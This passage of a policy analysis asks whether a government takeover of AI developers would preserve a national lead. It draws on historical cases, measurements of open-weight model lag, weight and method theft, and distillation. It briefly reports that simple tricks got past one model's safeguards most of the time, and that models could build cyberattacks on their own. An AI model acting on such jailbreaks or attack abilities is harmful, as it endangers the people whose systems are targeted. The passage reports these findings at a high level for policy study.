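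Ada had other difficulties besides isolation. The budget of the office responsible for spreading it peaked at $7 million, and the armed services fiercely resisted common standards. The Air Force sent nobody to a conference meant to enforce them. Ada has lasted in aircraft and railway control, where a software error can kill people, so the language itself was sound. Ding and Dafoe say that their cases illustrate their framework but cannot prove causation.

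Until 1997, the Pentagon had a general requirement to use the programming language Ada. Few civilian customers shared this requirement, and it was enough to leave the Pentagon's programmers with fewer tools and colleagues, even though the Pentagon never kept the language secret or took over a software company. A state-owned AI developer that worked mainly for the government might diverge from commercial practice in the same way, and secrecy would make this harder to notice.

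Ding and Dafoe also compare American policy on supercomputers and steel in the 1980s and early 1990s. The steel market was far larger, but the government protected supercomputers more actively. A company that had built one generation of supercomputers knew better how to build the next, and early sales helped it develop a library of software that newcomers lacked. By 1993 American firms held 85 per cent of the European public-sector market, though Japan's protection of its own industry kept them out of Japan. Steelmaking had become standardized, so the technology spread easily, and American negotiators were more willing to make concessions on steel.

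The US government could thus favour the chip industry, in which a lead helped a company get further ahead, without owning any chip companies. Such leads usually fade as a technology matures and designs become standard. Ding and Dafoe point to chips as an exception, because the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years and leaders always had something new to learn.

### Public-key encryption

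Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, kept an important mathematical discovery secret for more than 20 years and gained little from it. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, usually by courier. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ showed that this was unnecessary in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another the following year.

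A small example shows how Cocks's idea works, in the slightly more general form that outsiders later published. The recipient picks two prime numbers, say 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, along with an exponent, 3. To send the number 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to a private exponent, 7, and again takes the remainder after dividing by 33:

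31⁷ mod 33 = 4

Anyone can encrypt a message with the published numbers, but working out the private exponent requires the two primes. An eavesdropper can easily factor 33 into 3 and 11, but factoring the product of two sufficiently large primes takes far more computing power than they have.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the general idea and a working method in 1976, without knowing about GCHQ's work. The next year Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found the system described above. GCHQ acknowledged its own discoveries only in 1997.

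GCHQ kept its work on public-key encryption secret, but researchers elsewhere reinvented the methods without stealing them, so tighter security would not have helped. The central idea fits on half a page, and those researchers were working on the same problem because they expected computer networks to spread. GCHQ itself had little use for the methods, which were slow on the machines of the early 1970s and solved a problem that its couriers already handled. They became valuable when millions of strangers needed to send card numbers and passwords over the internet, and somebody had to publish them before they could be used that way.

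Another secret in the same field lasted longer. In 1974 researchers at IBM knew of a powerful technique for breaking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and used it to strengthen a cipher that became an American standard. The National Security Agency asked them to keep the technique secret. Academic researchers did not publish it until around 1990, which gave the agency a lead of about 16 years. How long a secret lead in mathematics lasts seems to depend on how many outsiders are looking for the same thing, and a government has little control over that.

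After losing control of the ideas behind encryption, the US government tried to control the products. It classed strong encryption as a munition, and for much of the 1990s American companies could generally export web browsers only with weak, 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French researcher broke one such key in eight days using idle computers. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries. Federal investigators looked into him but dropped the case in 1996. Later that year the government moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list, and in 2000 it lifted most of the remaining limits. By then American companies had complained for years that they were losing sales to foreign competitors.

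Export rules could not withdraw PGP, because its users had the whole program on their own computers. The June 2026 order against Anthropic worked immediately because the company could switch off its service.

### Stealth aircraft

Stealth aircraft are the best evidence that a rival can steal a secret and still fail to use it. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019), the research on stealth fighters that Ding and Dafoe cite, compares two rising powers that tried to copy the leading weapon of their day. Britain commissioned the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906 and made every existing battleship obsolete. Germany caught up in three to five years, even though it had only slightly more than a decade of experience building warships and its navy had ignored early intelligence about the new design.

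China began work in the late 1990s on an answer to the American F-22 stealth fighter, with advantages that Germany had lacked. In 2007, 2009 and 2011, Chinese hackers broke into the Pentagon's servers and gained access to about 50 terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also obtained the wreck of an F-117 stealth aircraft that came down in Serbia in 1999, and Russia and Israel helped it with other aircraft. Its fighter, the J-20, still took about 20 years to enter service, as long as the F-22 had. It arrived in 2017 with underpowered engines and features that made it easier to detect on radar.

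Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. On a stealth aircraft, three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make it visible to radar. Much of what engineers know about such problems is tacit, gained by trial and error. This knowledge is also spread across large teams (more than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35), so a single defector can reveal only a fraction of it.

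A country that copies a technology also needs the industry to build it. Soviet spies learned how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not precise enough to make them. In an interview in Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*, Mauro Gilli adds that stolen designs may be out of date or contain instructions that make no sense to an outsider.

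The original owner can lose this kind of knowledge too. The United States stopped making the F-22 in 2011, and an Air Force study commissioned in 2017 estimated that restarting production would cost $10 billion, a quarter of the cost of buying 194 new aircraft. The American government also lost the ability to make a material for its nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank, because it had kept few records and almost all the experts had retired or left. Relearning the process took ten years and more than $90 million. Taking over an organization therefore does not secure what its staff know unless they keep working.

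The Chinese example is weaker now than in 2019, when Gilli and Gilli doubted that China was close to solving its engine problems. Newdick (2026), in *How Many J-20 Mighty Dragon Fighters Does China Actually Have?*, reports that J-20s now come with Chinese engines and relays an estimate that the air force had received about 500 of them by mid-2026. The United States has 185 F-22s. RUSI's *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats* describes the upgraded J-20A as technologically mature and puts production at around 120 aircraft a year. Public sources are not enough to establish whether it matches the F-22, but the gap has clearly narrowed. Embedded know-how gave the United States an advantage for perhaps two decades, a long time in military competition, but not a permanent monopoly.

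A US Air Force study, reported in Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026), found that American success with stealth aircraft came from treating stealth as one component of a larger air operation. Chinese analysts had often misjudged how the United States used it. A rival could have an equal aircraft and still lack the tactics and training that made it effective.

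Gilli and Gilli's argument applies less to AI model weights than to the ability to train the next model and to fitting AI into weapons, which they expect to be difficult. Unlike a stolen blueprint, stolen weights are a finished product that needs only chips to run.

### The cases compared

The scores in the table are judgements of how far each technology has the three properties that a takeover for national advantage requires. Fissile material and stealth aircraft both score highly on all three, yet the state owned the plants that made fissile material and hired private companies, such as Lockheed, to develop stealth aircraft. The three properties may therefore make a takeover attractive, but they do not make it necessary. One likely reason for the difference is that the government already owned the bomb plants in 1946, whereas the aircraft companies were established private businesses willing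 to work under its secrecy rules. AI developers look more like Lockheed than the Manhattan District in this respect, although Lockheed depended on government orders for its stealth work and AI developers have many other customers.

| Technology | Could its holder keep rivals out? | Was it in few hands? | Did it keep its value under the state? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb designs | For four years, until the Soviet test | Yes | Yes | State ownership, with spies shortening the monopoly |
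| Fissile material and plants | Yes, from most countries | Yes | Yes | State ownership from the start |
| Power reactors | Partly | At first | Unclear, since the technology was immature | State monopoly until 1954, then licensed private ownership |
| Integrated circuits | For about two decades | At first | Untested, but costs fell through civilian sales | Private ownership, with military purchases and research money |
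| Ada | No, and nobody tried | No | Partly, as commercial software moved ahead | State standard, later dropped as a general requirement |
| Public-key encryption | Only until outsiders reinvented it, within about six years | At first | Little | Open publication, followed by export limits that gave way |
| Stealth aircraft | For perhaps two decades, despite theft | Yes | Yes, while experienced teams kept working | Private contractors working for the state |

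## Measurements of how long a lead in AI models lasts

Since late 2025, researchers' measurements have mostly placed the best open-weight AI models two to ten months behind the best closed ones. These leads are far shorter than the United States' four-year monopoly on the atomic bomb or its advantage in stealth aircraft, which lasted perhaps two decades.

Open-weight models are a good test of excludability because no state can keep their abilities to itself. Suppose a government seizes the best closed model in January and a foreign company publishes the weights of an equally good one in June. The government has had the ability to itself for five months at most, however well it guarded the model. A rival state might have caught up sooner with a secret model of its own, so the time open-weight models take to catch up is an upper limit on the time the rival takes. For China the two times seem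 close. On 20 April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.6, and its competitor Alibaba offered a preview of Qwen 3.6 Max without publishing the weights. Epoch AI scored Kimi K2.6 slightly higher.

### How the measurement works

Researchers can measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by scoring many models on the same tests and finding the date on which a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis built for comparing models over time. The best open-weight model was Moonshot's newest, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to score that high. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days,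 because no better open-weight model had appeared.

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, in an index. Because the scores have wide margins of error, it treats an open-weight model as level with a closed one unless the closed model's score is significantly higher. To decide this, its analysts recalculate the scores many times from resampled test results, and the open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher at least 5 per cent of the time. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was then five months old. But the plausible range for Kimi K2.6 ran from 148 to 159, so the two would probably count as level under Epoch's rule.

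### Estimates from general tests

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged behind the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3), with an average gap in scores of 7 points. At times there was no lag. In the summer of 2024 Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

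Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026, open models trailed closed ones by four months on average, with a gap of 8 points. The lag rises to six months if an open model must score strictly higher than the closed one to count as having caught up. The 8-point gap also suggests that four months understates the lag, because GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, differ by about as much.

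A separate 2026 study of 17 benchmarks, with about 110 data points, found longer lags. For each benchmark, the researchers set score thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model passing each threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 passed the same ones on 20 January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. Open-weight models trailed by four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on the eight private ones, whose questions developers cannot easily look up.

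The most likely reason for the difference is that developers of open-weight models train their models more for the public tests, or let test questions slip into their training data. A state's own problems are more like a private test than a public one, because no developer has trained a model on them, so eight to ten months may be the better estimate of how long a state could keep a lead to itself. The private figures have weaknesses too. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, which can set them up badly and lower their scores. OpenAI had some access to one of the private tests, and several others were not completely private.

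The method also leaves out gaps that are still open, where closed models have passed a threshold and no open-weight model has. The study therefore shows how long open models took to catch up in recent cases where they did, but nobody can yet say how long today's best closed models will stay ahead.

Researchers disagree about the trend. The same study found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 appeared, and has grown since. *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, found that the gap is shrinking. It divides the history of language models into three eras, each with its own tests, and concludes that the time open models take to catch up roughly halves with each era. In the second era, which began with o1-preview and was about reasoning, open models took 8.5 months to match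 the first closed model. In the third, which is about agents that carry out long tasks, Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six months.

Both findings could be right. An open model can quickly match the first model of an era when the leaders already have something better, and any trend measured from January 2025 starts from an unusually small gap. Three eras with hand-picked models are also too few to show that the time keeps halving. Raschka's figures for well-known releases rose from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 to 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, then fell to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro in 2026.

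Months can be hard to interpret, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) offers a way to translate them into ability. It uses data from METR, a research organization that estimates how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half the time. Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software, put the lag at 4.4 months. For closed models, the length of task doubles about every 5.5 months, so the leaders can manage tasks

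2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74

times as long as those that open models can. At the same rate, a ten-month lag would mean tasks about 3.5 times as long. Open models have been doubling faster, every 3.9 months, and would close the gap in about 11 months if both trends continued.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, since January 2023 | 3.5 months |
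| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| Study of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| Study of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Private tests | 8–10 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Tests of agents | 4.8 and 6 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |

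### Kimi K3.1 Pro and control over publication

The shortest recent lag comes from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot unveiled in October 2026 after further training Kimi K3, its July model. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that it had overtaken even OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis uses to compare new releases. Six weeks later it trailed the top closed models on that index by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). On the index for comparisons over time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 368 by then, 31 points more than Kimi. A comparison made in the week of a big open-weight release will therefore usually make the gap look small.

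A model's country of origin matters as much as its score. The best American open-weight model in December was Amazon's Ergo, which was 175 days behind at release, compared with 64 for Kimi. If the US government had banned American companies from publishing weights, the overall lag would have been the same, because the leading open-weight model is Chinese. If China had banned publication, the rest of the world would have had only models about six months behind, but China would still have had Kimi. A US government takeover of American developers could keep their weights off the internet, but it could not remove the foreign models that limit the lead.

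### Hacking as a test case

General indexes mix abilities that armed forces need with many that they don't. Hacking is a better test because it has obvious military uses, and because Anthropic deliberately held back a model, Claude Mythos Preview, for being too good at it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic employees, describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but gave it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar.

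Anthropic has an interest in making its models sound powerful, but the claim has outside support. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking skills of frontier models since 2023. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, puts Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April, among the largest jumps its researchers had seen. So a government that had taken over only Anthropic would not have had the new level of skill to itself for long, even within the United States.

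AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models in hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. On short exercises, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a whole company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. But the comparison was with models from before April, and the researchers warned that they could not tell from it whether open-weight developers would soon reproduce Mythos Preview's jump in ability.

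In July, Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported analysts' view that Kimi K3 could narrow the gap with the United States within weeks. Three days later, NIST published the American and British governments' assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. A model could therefore be within about three months of the frontier on a general index and still be far behind in hacking.

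The next Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, came closer. By September, five months after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities to build complete attacks by itself. In their tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards at least 64 per cent of the time. Fasano and colleagues were assessing a competitor's product, but the US government's testing centre had also called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations.

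In October Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated for Epoch AI that GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Later that month Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, showed that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on a widely used web browser, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the security updates that block them. These results do not prove that GLM-5.3 is as good as Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 was already available in August, and a lag of six or seven months would match it to the frontier of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos. But an ability that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April was, at least in a weaker form, free to download by the autumn.

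Other specialized tests show similar lags. Open-weight models trailed by about seven months on an Epoch AI test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

### What the comparisons leave out

Every figure so far compares models that the public can use, or whose results developers have disclosed. Developers finish a model some time before they release it. Cloutier and colleagues write that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They estimate a delay of about 114 days between the end of training for Mythos, assuming that was in mid-February 2026, and the release of Claude Fable, its public counterpart. Developers of open-weight models also have unreleased versions, so the true lead is

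lag between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release. If Anthropic had held back its model for 114 days and Moonshot had held back its own for 30 (an invented figure), the lead in finished models would have been 64 + 114 − 30 = 148 days, or nearly five months. If Anthropic's delay had been as long as GPT-4's, the lead would have been 252 days, or more than eight months.

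One attraction of a takeover is that a state that commanded a developer could use its models from the day they were finished. But the state may be able to get much of this early access by agreement. AISI, an arm of a foreign government, tested Mythos Preview although the public had no access to it.

Benchmarks also don't measure how dependable a model is in everyday work. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, yet they preferred Fable for their own work, partly because the software around it was better. Open developers can raise their scores by training on tasks that closely resemble a public test. Closed laboratories can train on the reactions of their many paying users, which is harder to imitate. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) calls this the first clear technical area in which closed laboratories can dominate.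 An armed force that needs a system to work the first time probably faces a longer lag than the indexes show.

But the lag may not matter for routine work such as a firm's accounts. Mozilla finds that either kind of model is good enough for tasks of less than eight hours.

Two countries with equally good models can still have unequal power, because each can run only as many copies as its chips allow. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and at one byte each they take up three terabytes, far more than a single AI chip can hold. Cheaper models can offset part of a disadvantage in chips. AISI calculated from list prices that, on tasks both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so one attempt with the American model cost as much as about 45 with the Chinese one. But extra attempts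 help only with tasks the cheaper model can do, and in the long simulated attack DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model seven months older.

The measured lag may depend on the leaders' willingness to sell. Rivals can study a closed model by using it, and some train their own on its answers, a practice called distillation. If this accounts for much of their speed, a state that stopped selling its best models would lengthen its lead. The figures would then understate how long a secret model could stay ahead, because they were measured while Anthropic and OpenAI were selling to almost anyone. The state could gain that extra time only by giving up the customers, which is the loss that the diffusion argument emphasizes.

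### What a lead of months is worth

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to bring ten years of military progress per year. At that pace, a four-month lead would equal a little over three years of progress at the old rate, and a ten-month lead would equal more than eight. Both are well short of the gap he sees in the Gulf War. At the slower pace in his November 2026 letter, the same leads would equal one year and two and a half years.

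The measurements cannot refute his claim that months might be enough, because they show how long a lead lasts, not what its holder can do in that time. The lead can also continue after a particular model loses its value. As long as a developer keeps producing better models, its government can always have one that is several months ahead of anything a rival can download, and can choose when to use it.

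The restricted release of Mythos Preview is evidence that a lead of a few months can be valuable. In that time its users found thousands of software flaws, and part of the benefit outlasts the lead because software companies can repair such flaws for good. An attacker could likewise steal information that stays useful for years. Neither example comes close to a permanent victory. Anthropic, still a private company, chose to withhold the model and decided which defenders would get it.

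The same figures support the claim that a captured model soon loses its value. jhallard expected hobbyists to be able to run a better model at home within a year, and Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year. Dwarkesh Patel's forecast of 12 months also looks reasonable so far, and the measured delays are all well short of the several years that would change his mind about a takeover.

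Even a short lead has value outside the military. Anthropic's revenue has grown to a yearly rate of more than $65 billion, by Cloutier and colleagues' estimate, although free models match its products within about half a year. Customers pay partly for convenience and support, but many evidently want the best model now. Their spending also pays for the next model, so a state that takes over a developer to capture its lead might disrupt the commercial use that helps maintain it.

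A government takeover could also erase a short lead by delaying new models. OpenAI and Anthropic together have recently released a model every 51 days on average. If reorganizing both companies under government control delayed them by two releases, they would lose about 102 days, which is longer than their measured lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro in December.

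## Evidence on theft, copying and secrecy

AI companies have held leads of only a few months while selling their best models to almost anyone, publishing some of their research and hiring one another's staff. A state that controlled these companies could stop the sales, publication and hiring. Whether its lead would then last longer depends on how rivals catch up. They can steal a model's weights, learn secret methods from documents or former employees, read published research, make the same discoveries themselves, or train their models on a better model's answers.

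### Stolen weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is the most detailed study of how to protect weights. It is based largely on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 who worked for leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. The study covers 38 ways of gaining access to a model's weights, according to Irregular, a security company whose chief executive is a co-author. The experts judged which of five classes of attacker could use each method, and the researchers then described five corresponding levels of security.

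| Level | Whom it is meant to stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and stronger groups attacking at random | Sound passwords, email security and encryption |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept on a few monitored servers |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Few people with access, guarded data centres, two independent layers of defence |
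| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage cut off from all outside networks, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

RAND concluded that nobody could reach level 5 in 2024, and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. This finding matters most for a takeover, but it is also the least certain, because the experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but not about the highest. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by the strongest states.

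Engineers were still writing the requirements for level 5 two years later, when the first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) appeared. The laboratories have said more about their security measures than about the levels they have reached. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stronger protections against criminal groups and other non-state attackers, but it excluded attacks by the most capable states. Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* relayed a report that OpenAI had tightened its physical security after saying that Chinese rivals had targeted it. Neither company claimed in these accounts that it could keep out a determined intelligence agency.

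RAND counts one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of a leading model leaked permanently, involving Meta's first Llama model and a model from the French company Mistral. Both leaks began with outsiders each company had trusted with a copy, so better defences against hackers would not have prevented them.

A company that sells access to its model will find the weights hard to guard. Weights take up terabytes, so a limit on how fast data can leave a data centre makes them slow to steal. At one megabyte per second, a thief would need 35 days to copy out a three-terabyte file, about the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. But if the company needed 100 times that capacity to send answers to its customers, a thief could copy the file out in about eight hours. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits, which some considered extremely useful and others thought ineffective and harmful to legitimate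 use.

Sella Nevo, the study's lead author, told AI Frontiers that nobody has a reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that an attacker cannot extract its weights. Only a model that stays offline can therefore have the strongest protection. A government could provide vetting, guards and intelligence about attackers without owning the company. A takeover would add the power to take a model offline and keep it there, which a company that depends on revenue from customers is unlikely to do by choice.

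### Leaked methods

In a second RAND study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, applied the same approach to methods, drawing on a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 experts. They cite an estimate that better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Over a year, that reduces the requirement by a factor of

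2^(12 ÷ 8) = 2.8

A rival that stole a year's worth of methods could thus do the same work with about a third of the chips. If it had the chips and engineers to use them, those methods would also help it build every later model, whereas stolen weights would give it only one.

Methods are also easier to steal. Workshop participants said that even the central idea of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

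The main defence is to divide the research into compartments, so that few people know more than one part. The lower levels of protection for methods are mostly good business practice, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that most leading developers might already have them. Level 4 is far more disruptive, because it restricts foreign travel, requires reviews of what staff publish, and forbids AI coding assistants that run on outside computers. At level 5, staff could work on the most sensitive methods only at approved sites and might have to live there. They also could not belong to more than one of the top compartments, although AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. The experts disagreed about whether high security was worth the burden, but they didn't dispute that the burden was heavy or that strong protection required it.

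A state could impose these rules more easily than a company, since it has security clearances and criminal penalties, but it would also lose people by doing so. AI Frontiers reports that by some measures nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China, and that the government might be unable to complete background checks on many of those it wanted to hire. Clearances also do not stop every leak. The National Security Agency began to require two people's approval for high-risk tasks only after Edward Snowden, a contractor with a clearance, took its secrets. Soviet spies got past the vetting of the Manhattan Project.

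### Departing staff

Employees who leave a company take some of its methods with them, even if they copy no files. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Far more often, researchers move lawfully between American companies. This spreads methods within the country and reduces one company's lead over another, but it does not directly help a foreign state.

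After a takeover, the government could bind staff to secrecy for life, as it does with nuclear weapons designers, but it could not easily stop them from leaving with what they know. Few employers in the 1940s wanted physicists who understood bombs, but the policy researcher Dean Ball told AI Frontiers that top engineers today would go to work at a startup if ordered to live in rural North Dakota. Even if the government took over every American developer, some engineers might go to foreign laboratories, which would shorten the American lead.

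### Publication and rediscovery

Leading American laboratories already keep their best methods secret, so a ban on publication would hide less than it would have ten years ago. A ban also wouldn't bind foreign companies such as DeepSeek, which published the weights of its R1 model and described how it built the model. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, DeepSeek's models rivalled leading American ones on several tests after training with about a tenth of the compute. American researchers also benefit from such publications, and those working on a secret project would find it harder to discuss them with outsiders.

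Selling a product can also reveal the idea behind it. Rivals could see that OpenAI's o1 worked through problems at length before answering, so they knew what to attempt, even though OpenAI kept its training methods secret. Customers cannot detect some other improvements, such as a subtle training trick, by using the product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore expect the advantage from a secret method to last from weeks to years, depending partly on how soon someone else discovers it.

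A takeover cannot stop foreign researchers from having the same idea, as Britain learned with public-key encryption. It could delay them by hiding evidence that an approach works, but only if rivals learned nothing from how the government used the resulting model. Chip restrictions can also slow independent discovery by limiting how many experiments foreign researchers can run, and the government can impose them without owning a developer.

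### Distillation

AI companies routinely make cheaper versions of their own models by distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". The same method works on another company's model. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train an Alibaba model. The university paid for each answer once and could then reuse it without querying OpenAI's models again.

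The dispute is about companies that do this on a large scale and against the seller's terms. Just Security recounts that when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. In a letter to two senators that June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, according to Euronext.

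| Developer | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Abilities allegedly targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning and the grading of answers |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis and vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding by agents and the use of software tools |
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million | Agents, software engineering and long tasks |

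Anthropic says that it traced the first three campaigns through technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff or led to particular DeepSeek researchers. Other companies had seen some of the same actors on their platforms. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the suspicious traffic moved to it within 24 hours. This evidence is detailed, but Anthropic holds most of it. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from a think tank that wants stronger protection for American AI, still describes the totals as allegations that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic also has a commercial stake. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, linked the dispute to how well the company could defend its position when it went public.

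The US government has since made the same accusation. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the country's cybersecurity agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, according to MeriTalk. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' development strategy.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not publicly responded to the February accusation when TechInformed covered it, and Alibaba did not immediately comment on the June letter. China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the September advisory by calling the charges groundless and describing distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). Chinese officials had been slightly more accommodating in private. At a July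 meeting in Chengdu, they said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to AsiaOne.

### How much ability passes this way

No one has published a reliable estimate of how much of the Chinese models' ability comes from distillation. AsiaOne quotes a US official as saying that the US government considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disputed this and named engineering, algorithms, data and model design as other causes.

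The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a developer gained by copying. DeepSeek accounts for the fewest in the table, yet in January 2025 its R1 model brought China to within about 3 points of the American frontier on Epoch AI's index, by SCSP's reading of the chart. The gap had been about 26 points in September 2023, and it grew again to about 9 by November 2025. DeepSeek may have relied more on OpenAI's models than on Claude, but the largest alleged campaign, Alibaba's, took place long after the gap was at its narrowest. As SCSP acknowledges, test scores can't show how much a developer learned by copying and how much it worked out for itself.

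Claude Mythos Preview provides a partial test of whether withholding a model slows rivals, because Anthropic never put it on general sale and rivals therefore had little chance to train on its answers. GLM-5.3, from Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), showed some of the same abilities about five months after Mythos was announced. That is close to the usual lag, which suggests that withholding one model gains little. But rivals could have trained on similar models instead, since OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5, which had comparable hacking skills, and Anthropic released Fable, the public counterpart of Mythos, in June. A much better test would require every American company to withhold its best model at once, and only a government is likely to arrange that.

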